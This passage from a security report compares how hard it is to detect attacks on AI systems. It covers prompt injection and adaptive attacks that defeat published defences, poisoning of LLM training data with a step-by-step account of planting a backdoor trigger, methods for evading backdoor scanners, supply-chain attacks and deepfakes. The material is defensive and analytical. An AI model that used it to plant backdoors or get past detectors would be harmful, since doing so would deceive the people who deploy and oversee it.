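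Successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts, but this doesn't show that the attempts were independent. The total combines hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, so it can rise steadily even if one attacker succeeds repeatedly and many never do. A few skilled participants did account for a large share of the successes.

A long run of failed attacks is also limited evidence of security. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that an assistant's resistance to 6,000 attempts "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and he still advises against using such systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. Statistically, 6,000 failures suggest that similar attempts succeed less than about 0.05% of the time, but they provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody tried.

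### What injection detectors catch

An organisation can place a detector in front of the model to check incoming text, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's own resistance. Even a simple detector catches a good share of well-known attacks.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own open-source detector on 8,276 attacks from three academic collections. In this test it used only pattern matching, which means searching for phrases and structures typical of known attacks. It caught 63% overall, but the rate depended heavily on how open the attack was:

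| Kind of injected text | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| Attempts to send out private data | about 99% |
| Open orders to ignore earlier instructions | about 92% |
| Subtle requests that resemble ordinary tasks | about 37% |

The first two kinds contain something distinctive, such as an outside web address or a stock phrase. The detector misses most of the third kind because it contains nothing that couldn't appear in an ordinary e-mail. Munirathinam considers this a limit of pattern matching in general. His evidence supports that for his own patterns, and he notes that other researchers found a similar gap.

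The false alarm rate also varied with the material. The detector flagged three (0.9%) of 339 harmless texts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks. On material from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, it flagged 11 of 97 harmless items (11%) and caught 17 of 35 attacks (49%). At the AgentDojo rates, if one document in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector would raise about 1,140 alerts per 10,000 documents, and five of them would be real. If one in 100,000 did, only about 0.004% of the alerts would be real.

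No office could check that many alerts by hand. A company considering such a detector should test it on a few thousand of its own old e-mails before looking at published detection rates, because the number of false alarms depends on what its mail normally contains.

Vendors' own safeguards can do better because the vendor knows the model. In coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. That reduction of about 70% is useful, but a persistent attacker still has plenty of chances to succeed.

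### Attacks designed around the defence

Most of these tests use attacks written before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and it can reverse a test's result.

In one of Reflection's tests of its model Beam, every injection used the same message, which posed as the user and asked the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. Success rates ranged from 0% to 43.4% across eleven models, and Beam's was 3.1%. Adding a short written policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results cut the worst model's rate from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection warns that the test measures resistance to only one fixed attack.

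Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with a program that adjusted its attacks over up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but the program eventually succeeded in most of the injection scenarios. The 3.1% figure alone gives a very different impression of the model.

Nasr and colleagues did this kind of test on twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them against the defended system, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the same defences by hand. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

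| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors that check the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector, designed to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
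| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first two rows and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The table leaves out two of the twelve defences because they mainly address jailbreaks, not prompt injection. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight injection defences, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

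These percentages are not comparable to the 0.5% from the Gray Swan competition. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker search at length before they judge the outcome, whereas Dziemian and colleagues include every failed attempt in their rate. A system could have an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt and still be broken by almost every attacker who keeps searching.

How far the results apply outside the laboratory depends on what an attacker can see. Against the four detectors, the program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, so it could tell whether it was getting closer to evading detection. A criminal who e-mails a company gets no such score and may not even learn whether the agent obeyed, but can install a freely available detector on their own computer and practise until a message passes. A defence that the attacker cannot obtain and that gives no feedback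 should hold out longer. The contest makes this less certain, because people with limited feedback succeeded every time on a selected subset of the tests, while the program succeeded 69% of the time.

Small changes to an attack can get it past Munirathinam's detector. One component uses a list of common synonyms to recognise reworded attacks. It caught 19 of 20 test attacks, but none of the 20 after he rewrote them with synonyms missing from the list. Another component looks for sudden changes in writing style but ignores short texts, so it missed every attack that he kept short.

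His full detector still caught all 20 of those short attacks, which he takes as support for combining different methods. But the attacks were adapted to only one component. When Nasr and colleagues attacked combinations of detectors as a whole, they got past those too. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of what Google's scan of public web pages found.

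### The output filter that leaked nothing

One recent result seems to contradict all this. Deep and colleagues report that a simple filter leaked nothing in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

In one experiment, a model tried to extract three secrets, such as an access code, from another model's system prompt. The attacking model sent ten prompts per round and used the replies to improve its approach. Written security rules failed in round 49, while placing the rules both before and after the user's text worked until round 277. In a 25-round trial, that second defence leaked at most a fragment of the instructions, so a short test would have made it look safe.

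The successful filter checks each reply, rather than the incoming text, and blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt before the user sees it. It compares strings of characters without interpreting them, so no wording can make it let a match through. It also has to recognise only a few known secrets, whereas an input filter has to cover every possible way of asking for them.

Catching system prompt text in a model's output is a much narrower task than detecting prompt injection. If an injected e-mail makes an assistant forward a contract to a stranger, the message may contain no text from the system prompt, and the filter would then let it through. The filter would also miss an injection that made the assistant delete a file or change a bank account number. The attacker in this experiment was also the user, so the results do not cover instructions hidden in a document.

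Even for secrets, the count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program that counted leaks looked for exact text from the system prompt, just as the filter did. The filter would therefore almost certainly have blocked any leak the program could count. A reply that encoded the access code or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed the filter and gone uncounted, a weakness that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but not how often a secret got out in another form.

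The total number of attacks is also unclear. Deep and colleagues describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which makes 30,000, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two configurations they tested. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing that the paper recommends. These problems don't justify rejecting the filter, which takes few resources and does its one job well. A table should list it as a defence against leaks of known secrets and leave its success rate out of the general prompt-injection row.

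### Detectors for adversarial inputs

Researchers went through the same cycle with adversarial images several years earlier. Many early detectors looked for statistical differences between altered and genuine images, or used a second model trained to tell them apart. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such methods and bypassed all of them. In their approach, the attacker adds the detector's score to the quantity being optimised and searches for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector.

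Some detectors had looked good only because of the test data. One worked on images of handwritten digits by detecting changes to the pixels at the edge, which are almost always black in genuine images. The attacks of the time altered those pixels, but an attacker who left them alone could avoid detection.

Later defences did little better. In 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye found that seven of nine recent defences worked mainly by making the gradient hard to calculate, and they broke six of the seven completely. Nasr and colleagues cite this history to warn people who now test LLM defences only on old attacks.

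#### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr, one of Nasr's co-authors, gave a more general reason for the failures in a 2022 paper. He showed that anyone who could reliably detect adversarial inputs could also build a model that classifies them correctly. Researchers have been trying to build such a model for a decade, with limited success.

If a detector protects a classifier against every change up to size ε, the two can be combined with a search to form a classifier that withstands any change up to ε/2. Protection here means that the detector accepts genuine images and, for any image altered by up to ε, either the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. When an attacker alters an image by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of the altered one for one that the detector accepts. Such an image exists because the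 genuine one is within that distance. Any image the search finds is at most ε away from the genuine one, and the detector has accepted it, so the original classifier labels it correctly.

A good detector would not immediately produce a usable robust classifier, because the search required would take far too long. The argument is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 13 published detectors and found that, for 11 of them, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. More likely, their developers had tested them with weak attacks.

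Robust classification remains unsolved. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best model classified 74% of images correctly under strong attack and about 94% without one. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. They estimated that scaling up the same methods would raise accuracy under attack to a plateau of around 90%, close to how well people do on the altered images.

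Buyers can use those numbers to check a vendor's claim quickly. A detector that keeps a system 90% accurate against changes of 16 steps would imply that a classifier can be 90% accurate against changes of 8 steps, well above the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved. A buyer who hears such a claim should ask who attacked the detector and whether they knew how it worked.

#### Detection outside the laboratory

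This evidence covers small changes to digital images. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a size limit (ε) and may prefer a visible change that works from every angle, like the stickers that misled Tesla's Autopilot. A person could see the stickers, but nobody checks the road for them in normal use. No published detection rate covers this kind of attack well enough to put in a table.

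The owner of a model can also look for signs that someone is preparing an attack. An attacker with black-box access may need to send thousands of nearly identical images to find one that works, and this pattern is easy to see in a log. The method fails when the attacker prepares the image on a similar model and sends only the finished version.

### Rating the two attacks

The grades below use the earlier scale of easy, moderate and hard, and apply to an automatic detector that has to flag an attack before the system acts. The system is an agent that reads outside e-mail and can send replies for prompt injection, and an image classifier that accepts pictures from strangers for adversarial inputs.

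| Attack | Detection difficulty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with familiar wording | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prompt injection adapted to the detector | Hard | High |
| Adversarial input | Hard | High for small changes to images, low for everything else |

A detector may catch over 90% of familiar prompt injections, but false alarms could overwhelm the staff who check the alerts, so the detection difficulty of these injections is above "easy". In a table with only one rating per attack, prompt injection is "moderate to hard" and adversarial input remains "hard".

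Part of the difference is how much work attackers must do to adapt to a detector. Someone who makes adversarial images already needs a program that searches for a harmful change, and making it search for changes that also evade a detector takes little extra effort. An injection needs no program, so many attackers copy text that worked elsewhere, which a detector can recognise. This advantage could shrink quickly if criminals start using LLMs to rewrite their injections, as Deep and colleagues did in their experiment.

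Detection also depends on what happens after the input. A successful injection usually has to make the agent do something, such as send a file to a new address, and a program can check that action without understanding the text that caused it. A successful adversarial input produces only a wrong answer, which looks the same as the model's ordinary mistakes. Checking actions can still miss an injection. In the Gray Swan scenario with the contract deadline, the harmful action was marking an e-mail as read, which a mail assistant might do hundreds of times a day.

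## Detecting poisoning and supply-chain attacks

Poisoning and supply-chain attacks are in place before anyone uses the system, so a defender has more time to look for them than an input filter has to check each input. But a planted backdoor is hard to detect because it does nothing unusual until someone triggers it.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

In the example below, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted backdoors in small language models to test a way of finding them.

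1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and writes training examples that begin with it. In each one, a user asks for a fact and suggests an answer, and the reply agrees with the user even if the suggestion is wrong.
2. The attacker gets these examples into the training data, among many ordinary ones with correct replies.
3. Training adjusts the weights to fit all the examples. To fit both kinds, the model has to agree with the user when the phrase is present and give the correct answer when it is absent.
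4. The developer tests the finished model on ordinary questions. None of them contains the phrase, so the model gets a normal score.
5. Someone later enters the phrase, and the model gives the attacker's answer.

A normal test score is therefore almost no evidence that a model is clean. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with a backdoor that leaks private data. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, but the agents' scores on MT-Bench, a general test for chatbots, fell by less than 1%. When the trigger was two or three words long, 0.1% to 0.3% of ordinary queries set off the backdoor by accident. A test of 1,000 ordinary questions would therefore set it off about one to three times, and the tester would still have to notice the leak.

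Poisoning without a trigger is easier to notice if it makes the whole model worse. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes label flipping, in which an attacker might relabel harmless samples as malicious. Ordinary tests measure this kind of damage unless the attacker has also tampered with the test data.

A backdoor's trigger need not be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others that need several short strings spread over a conversation. A tester who tries one phrase at a time would find neither.

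### Poisoned document stores

Many systems search a store of documents when answering a question and add the relevant ones to the model's input. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists these stores separately from training data among the ways an attacker can get into an AI system. In its example, an electricity-grid operator uses an assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure.

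Poisoning the documents a model retrieves doesn't change its weights, so a scan of the model would find nothing. This attack is easier to investigate than training-data poisoning, though, because the system can record which documents it retrieved for each answer. Deleting the bad document also stops it from affecting new answers, whereas deleting a poisoned training example doesn't fix a model that has already learned from it.

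An injection detector may miss the altered manual, because the manual may contain a false statement but no instructions. If the manual came from an outside supplier, the useful check is to compare it with the version the supplier issued.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to plant 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to place on the public web unnoticed.

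Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times.

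Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training, by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model on its usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well despite this more than 20-fold difference.

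The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to implant a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents was measured for one behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a more complex behaviour might need more. The experiment did not establish whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product. Their documents would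 also be fairly easy to filter out, since half a page of random tokens looks nothing like normal writing.

### Why spot checks miss poisoned documents

A small fixed number of documents is hard to find in a large dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 100,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

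For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At one a minute, that is 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which is harder if it contains plausible text instead of gibberish.

A program can check all 100 million documents, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about 0.25% of its alerts would be real.

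Spot checks work much better on small datasets. If a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 examples and 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Once someone knows the trigger phrase, a program can search for it in any amount of text. That helps an investigator after an incident, but not a developer who has no reason to suspect a particular phrase.

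### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

If the data is too large to check, a defender can examine the finished model instead. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this cannot always work. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

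One of their results applies to any model, but only if the inspector can do no more than send inputs and see outputs. The dishonest company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. To find an input on which the original and altered models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that this is computationally infeasible, as much of online security does. An inspector who can examine the model's internals might still notice the added check.

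Goldwasser and colleagues' other result covers an inspector who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company trains the model with the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one. They proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, are too hard to solve efficiently.

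The paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore stronger than its result for inspectors with full access. Later work has narrowed the gap. According to Khilar, other researchers have extended hidden backdoors of this kind to pretrained image models. Another group has built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs.

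All of these constructions require the attacker to control the training or the weights, so they describe a dishonest supplier better than a stranger who plants web pages. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of the training examples cannot get the same protection. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can learn it by running the same training.

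Kaneko tested this on four LLMs with seven to nine billion parameters. In one case, the trigger was a high number at a secret position in a list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's model recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all the numbers, neither model did better than chance, so the defender couldn't reconstruct the rule, but it was also useless as a backdoor.

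The hard part for a defender is getting examples of triggered inputs. With only ten, the defender's accuracy on the simple rule was no better than chance, and a company that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor starts with none. Kaneko's theorem is more useful after an attack, when logs may contain many triggered inputs.

### What backdoor scanners find

A backdoor scanner checks a finished model for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. The largest programme to develop such scanners was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs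 more computing power but was arguably more successful.

False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Grass then works like a trigger, even though no attacker added a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also found that scanners fitted too closely to the models they were developed on, so a good score in one round was weak evidence of how well a scanner would work on new kinds of model.

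#### Microsoft's scanner

The number of possible phrases makes a blind search for a trigger in an LLM impractical. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, get around this by using the fact that LLMs often memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and a poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples.
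2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It tries each string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the string while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

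The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed insult after the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

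These samples are small. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. If one in 1,000 models on a download site had a backdoor of this kind, about 8% of the scanner's alerts would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and under 0.5% at a rate of 20%.

The test also covered few kinds of backdoor. The researchers made 45 of the 47 poisoned models themselves, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. They focused on fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner is valuable but cannot certify a large frontier model. It adds that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory.

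Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on some of the same models. On twelve versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, their own scanner caught all twelve, while ICLScan caught a third and BAIT about 92%. The BAIT figure fits 12 out of 13 better than any result out of 12, so the scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning scanner, who found lower rates for both rivals than those reported in the rivals' original papers.

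#### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method looks for a trigger token by examining the suspect model's weights without running the model, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. It compares these results with those from about five clean fine-tunes of the same original. The token that stands out most is the suspected trigger.

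| Test of Khilar's method | Trigger token identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 14 of 14 |
| Attacker leaves the inspected layers out of the training and fills them with misleading changes | 0 of 16 |
| Attacker trains the model to keep the method's score low | 0 of 8 |

Even after the attackers in the last row hid the backdoor, it still worked every time and the model answered ordinary questions as well as before. As with prompt injection detectors, detection that was near-perfect against ordinary attacks failed completely against adaptive ones.

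Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs on large ones. Khilar also cites another method that examines weights, which separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At seven billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An early version of Khilar's method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none.

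#### Partial clues and live monitoring

A scanner can also produce a useful clue without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor. An investigator could try variations on these phrases, but an automatic check that flags a model only when it behaves badly would miss the backdoor.

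Another option is to monitor the running model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that separated normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models, even when the probes were trained without the trigger. A probe is of little use before release unless a test happens to contain the trigger. After release, it could raise an alarm when an attacker sends the trigger, if it also works on real backdoors.

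### What each check on a component proves

A company can check a package or model file in several ways before installing it. Each check answers a narrow question:

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one the hash was calculated from | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this file | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
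| File format | Loading the file should not run code, if the format stores only numbers | A backdoor in the numbers |
| Code scan | The code contains none of the patterns the scanner looks for | New or disguised code, or code fetched later |
| Test run in isolation | The component did nothing harmful during the test | Code that waits for a date, a place or a trigger |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't show that the file is safe, because an attacker can upload a malicious file and publish its matching hash beside it.

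A hash from a trusted source can still catch a swapped file. In the 2022 PyTorch attack, as Smith and Ingram explain, developers needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public site, and the installer gave priority to the public version. Comparing the download's hash with that of the genuine package would have revealed the switch. This check would not have helped LiteLLM users, because attackers released new malicious versions under the project's real name.

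Some model files contain code as well as weights, and a file in Python's pickle format can run that code as soon as someone opens it. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. A year later, researchers were still finding models there that used the same weakness. Keras, a machine-learning library, added a safe mode, but an attacker could bypass it by labelling a file as coming from an older version. A buyer therefore has to check what the software does with the file, as well as whether it has a safe mode.

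Checking files one at a time can miss an attack that is split between them. Arif and colleagues compared versions of their doctored wrapper and settings file. An inspector could easily find the trigger when either file contained all of it, but each file looked harmless when they split the trigger between the two and stored only hashes of the hidden values. The split version also needs a secret key on the victim's machine, which makes it harder to use in a real attack.

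#### How well component scanners work

The evidence on scanners for packages and model files is much weaker than the evidence on backdoor scanners. Smith and Ingram recommend scanning but give no detection or false-alarm rates. The 100 malicious models found on Hugging Face do not provide a detection rate either, because nobody knows how many others the scanners missed.

A company can test a scanner itself by preparing 50 harmless packages that imitate known attacks, mixing them with 1,000 packages it already uses, and counting how many of each the scanner flags. Suppose the scanner flags 45 of the imitations and 20 of the ordinary packages. If the company installs 500 new packages a year and one is malicious, it can expect about 11 alerts a year, of which about 8% are real. That share is low, but checking 11 packages a year is easy. False alarms matter less here than for an e-mail filter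 because a company installs far fewer packages than it receives messages.

### How long malicious components go unnoticed

Discovery times vary too much for one typical figure. The LiteLLM attack was discovered within hours and the torchtriton package within about five days. In 2024, a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks. In 2020, a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds went unnoticed for about nine months. Cycode's average of 258 days for supply-chain breaches includes the time to contain them as well as to discover them.

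Luck played a part in the quicker discoveries. A bug in the LiteLLM malware exposed it, and an engineer found the xz backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. Better-written code might have gone undetected for longer. These cases also understate true detection times because they exclude attacks that nobody has found yet.

There are no comparable times for backdoors in weights, because researchers planted the ones in these studies.

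### When code is easier to inspect than weights

Known malicious code is usually easier to find than a backdoor in a model's weights. Code consists of separate instructions, and a program that steals data has to contain some that read a password file or contact a server. Weights are billions of numbers with no such meaning individually. Once someone identifies a malicious package, other companies can search for the same file by its hash, but two models trained with the same trigger can have different weights and therefore different hashes.

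The order reverses when the code is new or well hidden and the backdoor is simple. A package may download its harmful part only after installation, or a trusted developer may slip a few harmful lines into a long program. But current scanners often find a fixed trigger in a small model, especially if the defender also has the original model. A company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its own examples may be more likely to find a planted example than a hidden flaw in the hundreds of packages it used.

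Suspicious weights are also harder to interpret than suspicious code. An analyst who finds code that sends passwords to an unknown server can usually say what it does, but an odd pattern in weights may be a backdoor or a harmless shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. The analyst has to find a working trigger to tell them apart.

### Rating the two attacks

The ratings below are for a security team that can open the files and has several days to check them before the system goes into use.

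| Attack | Detection difficulty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents in a very large training set | Hard | Moderate |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger in a small model | Moderate | Low |
| Backdoor in a large model, or one designed to evade scanners | Hard | Moderate |
| Genuine file that someone altered after its release | Easy with a trusted hash | High |
| Component with known malicious code | Easy | Low |
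| Component with new or hidden malicious code | Hard | Low |

If a table gives only one detection difficulty rating per attack, poisoning is "hard" and supply-chain attacks are "moderate". The supply-chain rating is less certain because it averages very different cases and nobody has published reliable detection rates for them.

These results also help reconcile the two published tables that seemed to disagree about poisoning. Arif and colleagues' "Yes" under "Detectable Offline" is reasonable for a fixed trigger in a small model. Foundjem and colleagues' "harder to detect" fits better when the model is large or the attacker knows the scanner.

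Detecting a poisoned model is "hard" for a company of any size that rents its model online and cannot use most of these methods. Such a company depends on its provider's checks.

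## Detecting deepfakes and extraction

A backdoor is something that doesn't belong in a model, but a deepfake call may be just a normal request in a familiar voice, and someone copying a model may send it only questions that any customer could ask. Deepfake detectors therefore have to find faint traces of the software that made the voice, and extraction detectors have to find patterns across thousands of accounts that each look ordinary.

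### How software clones a voice or a face

Many voice-cloning systems work in three steps:

1. One model turns a recording of the target, often less than a minute long, into a list of numbers that describes the voice.
2. Another model, trained on the speech of many people, takes those numbers and a typed sentence. It predicts a spectrogram, which is a chart of how strong each sound frequency should be at each moment.
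3. A program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

A fraudster who needs to hold a conversation can use voice conversion instead. They speak into a microphone, and the software replaces their voice but keeps the words and timing.

In a face swap, a model reduces the fraudster's face to a description of its expression, angle and lighting, then draws the target's face to match. The software blends the new face into each frame of the video. Lip-syncing changes only the mouth in a genuine video, while newer video generators can create the whole scene.

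Each method can leave traces. A vocoder may produce unnaturally regular patterns at some frequencies, and a swapped face may flicker or have a faint edge where the software blended it in. Most automatic detectors are models trained on real and fake recordings to recognise such traces, so they may miss a fake from a new generator that leaves different ones. An ordinary telephone line removes much of the audio evidence, because it carries only a narrow band of frequencies and compresses the sound.

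### How well people recognise deepfakes

People do little better than guessing when they try to spot deepfakes. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. For voices alone, the average was about 62%, but the interval ran from 38% to 83% because there were few studies.

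The preprint of this analysis was titled *As good as chance*, which is slightly too strong. The interval includes 50%, so the data are compatible with both pure guessing and a modest real ability. Either way, the ability is too small to protect a company. If half the items in a test are fake, an accuracy of 55.5% means the detection rate is only 11 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. For example, a clerk who caught 60% of fake calls would also distrust 49% of genuine ones.

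Training and technical help improve detection somewhat. Diel and colleagues found average accuracy of about 65% in experiments that gave people feedback, AI support or similar help. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) report 62.2% accuracy for faces in experiments meant to improve detection, and advise caution about the result's practical relevance. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found mixed results from such efforts. They also report that people and automatic detectors attend to different features, so combining the two might work better than using either alone.

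People may detect deepfakes better or worse in a real fraud than in these experiments. Participants know that some items are fake, whereas an accounts clerk who answers the telephone usually has no such warning. But the clerk may know the person being impersonated well and can ask a question that only that person could answer. Few experiments test this, because most participants watch or listen to recordings.

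### Laboratory results and real deepfakes

Automatic detectors do very well on datasets researchers built to test them, but much worse on deepfakes that have actually circulated. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service.

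Chandra and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table compares nine open-source detectors on their original test data and on the new material, and adds the best commercial detector of each kind. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and detection rate they report.

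| Material | Open-source AUC, original tests | Open-source AUC, real circulation | Best commercial detection rate | Best commercial false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 77% | about 21% |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 84% | about 7% |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 71% | about 1% |

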